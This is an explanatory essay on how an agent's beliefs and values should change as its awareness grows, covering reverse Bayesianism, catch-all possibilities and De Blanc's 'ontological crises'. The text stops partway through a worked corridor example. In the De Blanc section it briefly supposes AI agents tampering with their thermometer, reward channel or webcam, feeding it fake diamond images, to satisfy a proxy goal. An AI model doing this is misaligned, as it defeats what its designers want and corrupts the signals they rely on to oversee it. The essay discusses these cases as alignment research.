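# Beliefs and values when an agent's awareness grows

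## What changes when an agent discovers new possibilities

An agent's awareness is the set of possibilities it can take into account when making a decision. Awareness grows when the agent comes to consider a possibility it could not take into account before, as when a scientist hears of a new theory or a patient learns of a side effect she had never considered. Decision theorists study how an agent's beliefs and values ought to fit together in its choices, and they have mostly started from a complete list of the ways the world might be, which real agents don't have. When Iceland's first hydropower plant was built in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative, and the decision did not take coal's effect on the climate into account because the people making it were unaware of that effect.

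The Icelandic case comes from the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that standard, a moment's absent-mindedness limits awareness just as a missing concept does. Economists tend to use the word more narrowly. In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) distinguishes unawareness, which is a lack of conception, from a lack of information. Someone who wonders whether it will rain lacks information. Columbus, planning a sea route to India, could weigh shipwreck and turning back, but he could not have listed discovering a new continent as a possible result. In *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, Modica and Rustichini (1999) reject simple uncertainty as a model of ignorance because much of a person's ignorance is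 an inability to describe all the states of the world.

### Acts, states, outcomes and utilities

A tenant who cares about making ends meet is deciding whether to keep renting her apartment or buy another one. The case is Steele and Stefánsson's; the numbers are only illustrative.

| | Rent goes up (credence 0.4) | Rent stays the same or falls (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep renting | 2 | 10 |
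| Buy | 6 | 6 |

The rows are acts, the things she can do. The columns are states, features of the world that she does not control and is unsure about. Each cell stands for the outcome of an act in a state, and the number in it is the outcome's utility, which measures how good it is by her own standards. Her credences are her degrees of belief in the states, expressed as probabilities, so they add up to 1. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in its state and adds the results. Renting has an expected utility of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 and buying has 6, so she should keep renting.

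The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with a traveler who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how strong these preferences are by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and finding the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this, and so do 1, 4 and 5, which we get by multiplying the first set by 4 and adding 1. Such a change, u′ = au + b with a positive, is called an affine transformation. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, it changes the zero point and the size of the unit but preserves the ratios between differences.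 Applying the same transformation to the tenant's table changes 6.8 and 6 to 28.2 and 25, so renting is still the better option. If an outcome's utility is 2 before a discovery and 9 after it, the agent's values therefore may not have changed. To find out, one has to check whether the ratios between utility differences have changed.

The theory has two standard formulations. In Leonard Savage's, from 1954, states and outcomes are separate, and the agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. Richard Jeffrey's, from 1965, treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. The agent has a credence in each proposition and also assigns it a desirability, which is the value she places on its being true. Savage's separation makes it easy to say that a discovery about states changes only her beliefs. This is harder to say in Jeffrey's framework, because she can also want or fear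 the truth of any proposition she comes to have a credence in.

### Why conditionalization cannot handle a discovery

Savage and Jeffrey both let the agent bring her own credences to a problem, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had treated the probabilities as given. They still treated the possibilities as given, though, and so does the standard rule for learning. That rule is conditionalization. On learning that E is true, an agent moves her credence in any proposition B to her old credence in B given E:

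P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

Suppose the tenant learns that her neighbor's rent has not gone up. Beforehand, she gave this a credence of 0.5, made up of 0.1 for the case where her own rent rises anyway and 0.4 for the case where it does not. Her credence that her own rent will rise drops from 0.4 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. She rules out the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and scales up her credences in the rest until they again sum to 1.

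She now realizes that the owner might sell the apartment, leaving her without a home if she has not bought one. Her credences in the two columns already add up to 1, which leaves a credence of zero for a sale. No evidence E can raise it, because the credence of "sale and E" cannot exceed the credence of "sale", so P(sale | E) is zero divided by P(E), which is zero. She cannot conditionalize on the sale itself either, since that would mean dividing by zero. Karni and Vierø (2010) make the general complaint in *Reverse Bayesianism* that a Bayesian's universe only shrinks as information comes in, while experience and history are full of people getting used to things that were once inconceivable.

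The tenant started with no attitude to a sale at all, not even a credence of zero. She has now learned that the owner could sell, not that the owner will. This changes the list of possibilities over which she spreads her credence, but it gives her no new fact about the apartment to conditionalize on.

The change can strongly affect what she does. A third column for the sale would have a utility of 0 if she rents and 6 if she buys. If she gives the sale a credence of 0.2 and shrinks the other two credences in proportion, to 0.32 and 0.48, the expected utility of renting falls to 5.44 and buying becomes the better option. Shrinking them in proportion is a substantive assumption, called reverse Bayesianism, that does not follow from conditionalization.

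One might try to save the old rule by giving the tenant a catch-all from the start, a placeholder possibility meaning "something I have not thought of", with some credence set aside for it. When she later thought of the sale, she would draw its credence from the catch-all. But it is hard to say how much credence to set aside when she knows nothing about what the placeholder contains. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces this worry through several decades of philosophy and argues that it does not defeat the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson are less hopeful, because to understand "all the other ways the world might be", an agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which she lacks. They accept a more modest placeholder for an agent who suspects that she has left something out. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an economic model of agents who learn about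 causes, starts with an agent who has no such suspicion. Even if surprises have repeatedly led her to abandon her beliefs, she is certain each time that the truth lies among the models she is now considering. A later part of the paper adds an agent who is aware that she may be unaware of something.

A catch-all would solve only part of the tenant's problem. It reserves some credence for possibilities she hasn't thought of, but it doesn't determine how much of that credence belongs to the sale or how good or bad she should consider an unnamed possibility to be.

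### Expansion, refinement and replacement

The possible sale is an expansion, since it lies outside everything the tenant had considered. If she then hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would matter to her as a buyer, she refines her old possibilities by dividing them into finer ones ("buy, rent up, interest up" and "buy, rent up, interest not up"). Replacing concepts is more drastic. Suppose a patient has always chosen among homeopathic remedies by their potency, then learns that homeopathy has no effect beyond the psychological. Most of the distinctions she used no longer belong in her understanding of medicine, so she must describe her options afresh rather than add new possibilities or divide old ones.

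Steele and Stefánsson mention the believer in homeopathy as a case in which rational learning removes concepts, but they leave such cases for future work. Their theory covers expansion and refinement, and the distinction between those two is itself open to dispute. De Canson describes someone holding a wrapped book who wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. Coming to think of paperbacks and hardbacks, or of poems in prose and in verse, clearly refines the old possibilities. Coming to think of short stories looks like expansion, but de Canson models it as refinement too, because the possibility "neither a novel nor poems" was already there to be divided.

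It also matters whether the gap lies among the states or among the outcomes. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, imagines a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner hasn't thought of a tsunami at all, a state is missing. If she has thought of a tsunami but hasn't distinguished one from the east from one from the west, her states are too coarse. Dietrich calls both state unawareness, and notes that outcome unawareness can take the same two forms. Economists have written much less about outcome unawareness. Yet a new outcome requires the agent to judge how good or bad it is, which a new state may not. Karni and Vierø give the example of syphilis, which Europeans came to know after the voyages to the New World. It was a new consequence of sex, and people had to judge how bad it was as well as how likely. Still, an agent who expands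 or refines her possibilities usually keeps many of the old outcomes, so her old utilities still have something to refer to, but she may not keep those outcomes if her concepts are replaced.

### One agent, two questions

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives an example in which the old outcomes do disappear. An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space, such as a room, at a particular temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, and temperature depends on the motion of atoms, so the utility function ultimately scores arrangements of moving atoms. Then the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model of the world may not include them at all.

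The agent used to spread its credence over arrangements of atoms, and it must now spread it over quantum states, which were not among the possibilities it had considered. It should not discard all its old beliefs. Presumably it should still expect the room to warm up when the heater is on. But conditionalization does not determine which of the old relations among its beliefs should survive, because it only redistributes credence over possibilities the agent already recognized, so the agent needs a further principle.

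The agent's scoring rule took the motions of atoms as its input, and the new model does not include them, so it is unclear what the agent's goal now refers to. De Blanc uses "ontology" for the agent's model of its environment, meaning the states and objects in terms of which it predicts and evaluates, and calls this problem an ontological crisis. Accurate probabilities do not resolve the crisis, because the agent could have flawless credences about every quantum state and still have no way to rank one above another. It would then have no expected utilities and could not choose.

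A human engineer would hardly notice the difficulty, because physicists speak of temperature in quantum theory too, and people also know temperature in other ways, such as by reading thermometers and feeling cold. De Blanc's agent has only its formula. Its builders could make it care about its thermometer reading instead, since its sensory inputs stay the same when its theory of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders wanted a warm room, and the reading is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. De Blanc instead proposes translating the old utility function into the new ontology by mapping new states onto old ones.

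Different groups took up the questions about belief and goals at different times. Logicians and computer scientists were the first to study the question about belief. Schipper credits Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern with the first formal treatment of awareness, in 1988, and economists, including Modica and Rustichini, followed in the 1990s. Philosophers of science had already encountered the problem of scientific theories that nobody has yet thought of, and Abner Shimony had written about catch-alls in 1970, but philosophers did not return to awareness growth in large numbers until after 2016. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* starts from Richard Bradley's 2017 book, *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Steele and Stefánsson, whose book appeared in 2021, say that they take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of values to others. The question about goals has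 mainly interested writers on AI alignment, the effort to make artificial agents pursue what their designers intend. De Blanc's 2011 paper, which grew out of conversations in 2009, is an early statement of that question.

Economists, philosophers and alignment writers have proposed four views of what changes when an agent's awareness grows. According to Karni and Vierø, only beliefs change. The agent ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as before, but shifts some probability to the new possibilities. De Blanc thinks a goal can lose its meaning when the agent abandons the ontology that defined it, so the agent has to translate the goal before it can plan. In Dietrich's account, the agent revises utilities and probabilities by parallel rules, applying an affine transformation to the utilities of surviving outcomes and rescaling the probabilities of surviving events proportionally. *Learning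 the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) follows Jeffrey in attaching credence and desirability to the same propositions, so an agent who divides a proposition more finely may revise both at once.

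## The view that only beliefs change

Savage's theory takes the list of states as given, so an economist who wants to model a growing list has to explain where the states come from. Karni and Vierø construct them from the acts an agent thinks she can perform and the outcomes she thinks those acts can have. They define a state as a function that assigns one outcome to each act, so knowing the true state means knowing what every act would lead to.

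Suppose a patient can take medicine f or medicine g, and she thinks each will either cure her or change nothing. Because each of the two acts has two possible outcomes, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take f | cure | no change | cure | no change |
| Take g | no change | cure | cure | no change |

She then learns that medicines of this kind can damage hearing, which had never occurred to her. With three possible outcomes for each of the two medicines, there are now 3 × 3 = 9 states. This is an expansion, because the four old states remain and the five new ones are those in which at least one medicine damages her hearing. Learning of a third medicine would instead refine her states. Each of the four old states would split in two according to whether the third medicine works, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. One of Karni and Vierø's examples of a new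 act is options trading, which gave investors a new way to make and lose money but no new outcome to evaluate.

The patient can give some states a credence of zero. If she is sure that exactly one of the medicines works, she does this with s3 and s4. Karni and Vierø also want to explain how evidence can raise such a credence. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but they did not think that one could lead to the other. Conditionalization can't raise a credence from zero, so Karni and Vierø use the same rule here as they do for new outcomes.

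To derive credences and utilities from preferences, they assume that the agent can rank many imaginary bets as well as the two medicines. One such bet would cure her for certain in s1 and, in every other state, give her a coin toss between a cure and no change. At each level of awareness, her preferences among these bets obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory. She therefore has one set of credences and utilities before the discovery and another after it.

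### Two axioms that link before and after

Expected utility theory doesn't connect the two sets. The patient used to rank bets on four states with two possible prizes, and she now ranks bets on nine states with three. She could reverse all her earlier judgments and still maximize expected utility at both times. Karni and Vierø rule this out with two further axioms. Below, a ≽ b means that she liked a at least as much as b before the discovery, and ≽* is the same relation after it.

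The axiom of invariant risk preferences is about lotteries with known probabilities. For any lotteries p and q over outcomes that she is aware of both before and after the discovery,

p ≽ q if and only if p ≽* q.

The traveler described earlier was indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If she hears of Reykjavik, the axiom requires her to remain indifferent at exactly 3/4. It therefore preserves how strongly she prefers one old outcome to another, as well as her ranking of them.

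Awareness consistency is about bets on states. Take any two bets a and b on the old states. Extend them to a* and b*, which pay the same as a and b in the old states and the same as each other in every new state. Then

a ≽ b if and only if a* ≽* b*.

The new states give her no reason to favor either bet, so she should choose as she did before she heard of them. This is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two acts should not depend on the states where they have the same result.

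From these axioms Karni and Vierø derive their Theorem 1. Let P and U be the agent's credences and utilities before the discovery, and P* and U* those after it. For any old states s and t to which she gave some credence, and any lottery p over old outcomes,

P*(s) / P*(t) = P(s) / P(t) and U*(p) = U(p).

Invariant risk preferences implies that U and U* rank the old lotteries identically, so on those lotteries they can differ only by an affine transformation, and we can choose the zero point and unit of U* to make them equal. (Dietrich's rule for utilities keeps the transformation explicit.) The expected utilities of a* and b* contain the same terms for the new states. These terms cancel when we compare a* and b*, leaving a comparison of a and b over the old states, weighted by P*. Awareness consistency implies that this comparison must always give the same result as it did with weights P.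 Since only one set of credences can represent a given set of preferences of this kind, P* must equal P on the old states apart from a constant factor.

That factor is the total credence she still gives to the old states. If she later learned that none of the new states was the true one, conditionalization would take her back to the credences she started with, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism".

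Karni and Vierø assumed the theorem's equation U*(p) = U(p) when they adopted the axiom of invariant risk preferences. It isn't a finding about how people or ideal agents respond to discoveries. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) later proved in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences* that this axiom is redundant, because it follows from awareness consistency and the axioms of expected utility.

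Suppose a yields the lottery p in every old state and b yields q. Before the discovery, the agent prefers a to b exactly when she prefers p to q. By awareness consistency, she has the same preference between a* and b*, which differ only in yielding p or q in the old states. After the discovery, an expected utility maximizer prefers a* to b* exactly when she prefers p to q at that time. So the discovery leaves her ranking of p and q unchanged. The shorter list of axioms makes the theory neater, but it still assumes stable values. Anyone who thinks a discovery can change how much we want familiar things must now reject awareness consistency, which at first looked like an axiom about beliefs.

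### What the patient should do

Suppose the patient initially has a credence of 0.6 that only f works (s1) and 0.4 that only g works (s2). A cure has a utility of 1 and no change has a utility of 0, so f has an expected utility of 0.6 and g has 0.4. After learning that f might damage her hearing, she gives a credence of 0.2 to one new state, in which f damages her hearing and g changes nothing. To keep her credences in the old states at a ratio of 3 to 2, she must multiply both by 0.8.

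| | Only f cures | Only g cures | f damages hearing, g changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| Credence after | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Utility of f | 1 | 0 | u |
| Utility of g | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expected utility of f is now 0.48 + 0.2u, and that of g is 0.32. She should therefore still take f if u is above −0.8, which means that damaged hearing would be less than four fifths as bad for her as a cure would be good, measured from no change.

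The theory determines neither the 0.2 nor u. If she had given the new state a credence of 0.05, she should have taken f as long as u was above −3.8. With a credence of 0.5, the threshold would have been −0.2. If both medicines had damaged her hearing in the new state, neither number would have mattered, because 0.2u would have appeared on both sides of the comparison and f would still have had the higher expected utility, which illustrates awareness consistency.

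Karni and Vierø admit that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but they argue that standard Bayesian theory has a similar limitation. Its updating rule doesn't supply an agent's prior credences. Savage derived those from the agent's preferences, and one can likewise derive the 0.2 from the patient's preferences among bets once she is aware of the new state. This is a fair reply about the 0.2, and one could say the same of u. But an observer must watch the patient choose after the discovery before using the theory to predict much about her treatment.

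In their 2018 comment on Karni and Vierø, Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi showed that an agent who discovers a new outcome may reverse her preferences among the available acts in any way without violating the theory. This is true even if an observer knows the order in which she ranks the outcomes. For instance, if the observer knows that the patient prefers a cure to no change and no change to damaged hearing, then u must be below zero, but the observer still can't tell whether it is above −0.8. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, replies that the criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct states, not to reverse Bayesianism itself.

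Chakravarty, Kelsey and Joshua Teitelbaum try to make the theory more usable by adding an assumption they call act independence. With it, someone who knows the probabilities of the new events can work out all the other revised probabilities. But someone still has to supply the 0.2, and a rule for probabilities can't determine u.

The theory makes firmer predictions about bets with familiar prizes. Suppose one ticket pays the patient a prize if f alone would cure her, and another pays the same prize if g alone would. She should consider the first ticket one and a half times as likely to pay as the second, both before and after she learns about the hearing damage. If she comes to think them equally likely to pay, she has violated reverse Bayesianism. Some philosophers think she might be right to do so and have offered counterexamples to the rule.

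Karni and Vierø's original rule for beliefs required that a state the agent takes seriously before a discovery remain a serious possibility afterward. In 2020, they and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey dropped this requirement. Their example is an injured athlete considering a painkiller. He is sure that he can't compete next month without it, and thinks he has an even chance of competing with it. Either way, he expects to be ready by next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation and will certainly miss next month's competition, and he may never compete again.

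The athlete must give up one of his two old states, the one in which the drug gets him ready in a month. The revised rule preserves the probability ratios among surviving old states, but only one survives, so the theorem doesn't constrain how he divides his credence between that state and the new one in which the drug ends his career. His utilities for competing next month and next year must stay exactly the same, however, so a discovery can overturn all his beliefs about the drug without changing how much he values anything he already knew about.

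### Reasons for holding values fixed

An agent's choices depend on both her credences and her utilities, so a change in her choices does not reveal which has changed. Suppose the patient switches from f to g. She may be horrified by the thought of losing her hearing, she may have become less confident that f will cure her, or she may care less about a cure than she did. If all of these can change freely, her old preferences don't help us predict or assess her new ones. To compare them, a theorist has to hold something fixed, and Karni and Vierø present invariant risk preferences as the axiom that connects the old preferences to the new ones.

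This argument supports having a fixed point, but it gives weaker support for choosing values as that point. One could instead keep the probability ratios fixed and let the utilities of old outcomes change. An assumption can also be useful without being true. Schipper acknowledges this when he discusses comparisons between an agent who is aware of an event and one who is not. He likens reverse Bayesianism in that setting to the common prior assumption, which says that people start with the same beliefs. Economists use that assumption to isolate the effect of different information, not necessarily because it is realistic.

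A better philosophical reason for this view is that someone who discovers a new fact about the world need not revise what she wants from it. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who cares only about eradicating weeds and pests. She is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and she has not considered that the moth might become a pest itself. Once she considers this, she may well decide against releasing it, because she still wants to eradicate weeds and pests.

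New acts fit this pattern well. An investor who learns about options can keep valuing money as she did before. A new outcome requires a new judgment of value, but the patient can add it without changing the old ones. Theorem 1 describes this kind of addition when it extends U to U*.

The reason no longer applies when a discovery changes what the old outcomes are. The axiom of invariant risk preferences covers only outcomes that the agent recognizes both before and after the discovery. If a discovery replaced every outcome she used to think in terms of, there would be no lotteries for the axiom to cover, so it would be trivially true and give her no guidance. The believer in homeopathy who learns that potency makes no difference is partly in this position.

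Fixed values also make the theory easier to test. Suppose an agent reverses her ranking of two bets that offer only familiar prizes and have the same outcomes in all the new states. If her values are fixed, the ratios between her credences must have changed, and she is not a reverse Bayesian. If the value of the prizes could change, a defender of reverse Bayesianism could always explain the reversal that way. An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by using a single prize. The agent compares a ticket that gives the prize in s1 with a lottery that offers it at known odds. The experimenter can infer her credence in s1 from the odds at which she is indifferent, provided she still wants the prize. Testability is therefore a stronger reason to assume fixed values in studies of ordinary choices, which have many different outcomes, than in simple experiments.

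Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, are unsure about the assumption that only beliefs change. They think it may be justified when people receive information of a kind they had anticipated, but is less compelling when people conceive of something entirely new. They tested the assumption in the laboratory and could not reject it. They also point out that Schipper developed an expected utility theory for agents with differing awareness in 2013, both with the assumption and without it, so theorists who model unawareness need not hold values fixed.

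### How widely theorists share the assumption

Ma and Schipper found that every approach to extensive-form games with unawareness, and every application of unawareness, that they knew of assumes that a player's values stay the same as her awareness grows. An extensive-form game is a tree whose branches are the players' possible moves and whose endpoints carry payoffs. A player who is unaware of some moves has a smaller tree in mind. Game theorists give each endpoint of the smaller tree the same payoff as the corresponding endpoint of the larger one, so when a player becomes aware of a new move, her tree grows but the payoffs she already knew about don't change. The theorists rarely state this as an assumption about values because they build it into the definition of the game.

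Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, let beliefs change far more freely than Karni and Vierø do but still hold utilities fixed. They imagine two health insurance contracts with identical coverage. One lists a $500 deductible for surgery. The other lists a $500 deductible for a laminotomy, a kind of back operation, and $500 for other surgeries. A consumer who has never heard of laminotomies, or hasn't thought about them, may think surgery is more likely when she reads the second contract and be willing to pay more for it.

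In Ahn and Ergin's model, the consumer attaches a weight to every event that a contract lists. Her credence in an event is its weight divided by the total weight of all the listed events. Suppose a contract lists only "surgery" and "prenatal care", each with a weight of 1. Her credence in surgery is then 1/2. Now suppose the contract replaces "surgery" with "laminotomy", which has a weight of 0.5, and "other surgeries", which has a weight of 1. Her credence that she will need surgery of some kind rises to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A reverse Bayesian who made the same refinement would have kept surgery exactly as likely as prenatal care.

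Ahn and Ergin allow this flexibility to accommodate findings like those of Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, whose 1978 experiments showed that car mechanics judged the likely causes of a breakdown differently depending on how finely the list of causes divided them. Ahn and Ergin give up the principle that an event's probability should not depend on how someone describes it, though they grant its obvious appeal as a standard of rationality. They keep a single utility function for all descriptions. Under their axiom of state independence, the consumer dislikes paying $500 equally whether the word in the contract is "surgery" or "laminotomy". This is very plausible for deductibles, but it is less clear that a patient would feel the same about the operations themselves once someone had described them to her.

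Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given, but they do not argue that awareness growth leaves those ends unchanged. They also think that ends matter to the study of belief, since their definition of awareness depends on the decision an agent is making. An agent's values therefore help determine which gaps in her awareness are worth studying, even though the theory does not describe how those values might change.

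### Agents who expect to be surprised

The patient in Karni and Vierø's original theory never suspects that her list of outcomes is incomplete. Their 2014 working paper *Awareness of Unawareness*, published in a journal in 2017, removes this limitation.

They add a catch-all outcome, x, which means "none of the outcomes I know of". It stands for an unknown result of an act rather than an unknown state of the world. A patient with two medicines and two known outcomes then has nine states from the start. She can describe four of them fully, and in the other five at least one medicine leads to x. She can therefore consider one medicine more likely than the other to lead to x.

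Karni and Vierø want to infer her attitude to x from her choices, but nobody can give her an outcome that nobody has thought of. They therefore allow a bet to yield x only in states where some medicine does lead to x, because someone will then have discovered what x is and can deliver it. They add a separability axiom, under which her ranking of what a bet yields in those states does not depend on what it yields elsewhere. They then derive a credence for every state and a utility for x from her preferences among the permitted bets. A high utility represents excitement about the unknown, and a low one represents fear.

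Their example compares an old medicine with a long record and a new one that did better in trials but may have side effects nobody has seen yet. To illustrate how the attitude to x can determine the choice between them, let success have a utility of 1 and failure 0.

| | Credence | Old medicine | New medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the new one succeeds | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
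| Only the old one succeeds | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both fail | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old succeeds, new surprises | 0.1 | 1 | utility of x |
| Old fails, new surprises | 0.1 | 0 | utility of x |

The old medicine has an expected utility of 0.5. The new one has 0.6 plus 0.2 times the utility of x, so the patient should take the new one only if the utility of x is above −0.5. If she fears the unknown enough to give x a lower utility than that, she will bet on the new medicine to succeed but take the old one. Karni and Vierø suggest that an observer could use this pattern to detect that she knows her awareness is limited. If she were aware only of success and failure, she would take the medicine she considered more likely to succeed.

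So this extension adds something to the agent's values, but it preserves the view that discoveries change only beliefs. Karni and Vierø again assume invariant risk preferences for the known outcomes and again prove that the probability ratios among the fully described states stay the same. They also let a discovery raise or lower the agent's sense of her own ignorance. Explorers who mapped a new region had fewer left to find, while biologists who learned the structure of DNA had many more questions. If the patient's credence in further surprises stays the same, all the credence for a newly discovered side effect comes proportionally from the states she could already describe. If her credence in further surprises falls, some of the credence for the side effect comes from the states she had set aside for surprises, and the total for her old fully described states could rise or fall.

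No comparable rule governs the utility of x. Suppose the patient dreads the unknown and then discovers that the new medicine's hidden effect is to make her sleep better. She must now assign a utility to better sleep, and the axioms do not tie it to the utility she gave x. She also needs a utility for a new placeholder, "none of the outcomes I know of now", which may differ from the old one. A fearful agent might become more relaxed after a run of pleasant surprises, but Karni and Vierø do not explain how she should do so.

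In recent work, too, the agent's beliefs change while the agent's values stay fixed. In one example from *Unintended Consequences*, the 2026 paper by Joseph Halpern, Evan Piermont and Vierø, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras because he believes that hunting will wipe them out. It has not occurred to him that people might breed cobras for the money. The governor loses two units of utility for each unit of the snake population and one more for the bounty. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the snakes multiply and he gets −5. He then adopts a new model of what causes what and withdraws the bounty, but his utility function stays the same.

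Utility in this framework is a variable in the causal model. An agent can be wrong about what raises or lowers it, and she can correct the error by observing what happens. Questions that seem to be about values, such as whether she would enjoy a new kind of life, become questions about causes, and she answers them by revising her beliefs. She has no way to ask whether the variable is the right thing to pursue.

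For an agent who suspects that her causal models are incomplete, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø add a number v*, her best guess at the value of a discovery that would overturn her beliefs. If she thinks that an act has a probability ξ of leading to such a discovery, its value is

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (the act's expected value on her current beliefs).

She updates ξ as she gains experience, but v* stays fixed. Because v* is also the same for every act, she can think that one experiment is more likely than another to surprise her, but not that its surprises would be better.

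Schipper's 2025 paper goes further. He doubts that an agent should keep her probability ratios when the list of possibilities behind them has turned out to be defective, especially after what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. He therefore lets the agent be uncertain about her own credences. Suppose she has 90 percent confidence that an event has a probability of 1/2 and 10 percent confidence that it has a probability of 2/3, and she acts on whichever view she trusts most. She then becomes aware of a second event. The first view can be extended to cover it in ten ways, and she divides her 90 percent evenly among them, giving each 9 percent. The second view can be extended in only one way, which keeps the full 10 percent. She now trusts that extension most, so she switches to a probability of 2/3 for the first event, even though she applied reverse Bayesianism to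 every view.

This repair changes only beliefs. Paul thinks a transformative experience such as becoming a parent can change what people care about as well as what they know. Schipper's rule can change an agent's probabilities after such an experience, but not her utilities.

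## The view that goals lose their meaning

The axiom of invariant risk preferences gives no guidance to the agent that wanted a warm room and then learned quantum physics, because that agent may recognize none of its old outcomes. De Blanc asks what such an agent should want now. He treats the change of belief as complete, since the agent already has a new model that it considers more accurate. Karni and Vierø instead hold utilities fixed and derive a rule for credences.

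De Blanc writes for programmers. A programmer who assigns utilities by hand has to understand the states she scores, and she may not understand an ontology that the agent has learned from experience. But an agent that can never improve on the programmer's ontology won't be very capable. De Blanc therefore wants the agent to start with an ontology its programmer understands and to keep its goal when it later replaces that ontology.

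The programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's percepts, or raw inputs, such as a thermometer reading. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc objects that the agent may manipulate the thermometer reading or the reward. In *Ontology identification*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds. It could build a device that takes over the webcam and feeds it pictures of diamonds.

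### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix A lists the probability of each observation in each state. When the agent changes models, its possible actions and observations stay the same, but the states can be entirely different.

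Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The programmer defined the utility function U on the states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. One can write φ as a matrix with a column for each new state, and the numbers in each column add up to 1. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

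(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o, s) × U(o), adding over all old states o.

If s corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the utility of s is 7. Because each column adds up to 1, applying an affine transformation to U changes U∘φ by the same transformation, so the programmer's arbitrary choice of zero point and unit makes no difference.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a matching. He expects successive models to resemble each other because they resemble the same reality.

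To measure closeness, he adds a map from old states to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ. Each model should be able to simulate the other. Suppose the agent uses φ to translate a new state into old states, predicts the result of action x with the old model, and uses φ⁻¹ to translate the prediction back. The translated prediction should roughly match the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

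De Blanc measures the remaining error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log [P(i) / Q(i)].

It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to results that are likely under P. If a result has probability 1 under P and 1/2 under Q, the divergence is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. If Q gives the result only 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. De Blanc treats each column of a matrix as a distribution and adds up the divergences of all the columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

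Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula above follows De Blanc's text. His printed formula has an extra factor in both terms for observations, which would make the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The utility function U does not appear in the formula. De Blanc chooses the translation by comparing predictions and only afterward applies it to the goal.

### A corridor with an extra location

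De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, but it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that reduce the error. The search can get stuck, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. This was φ:

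| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
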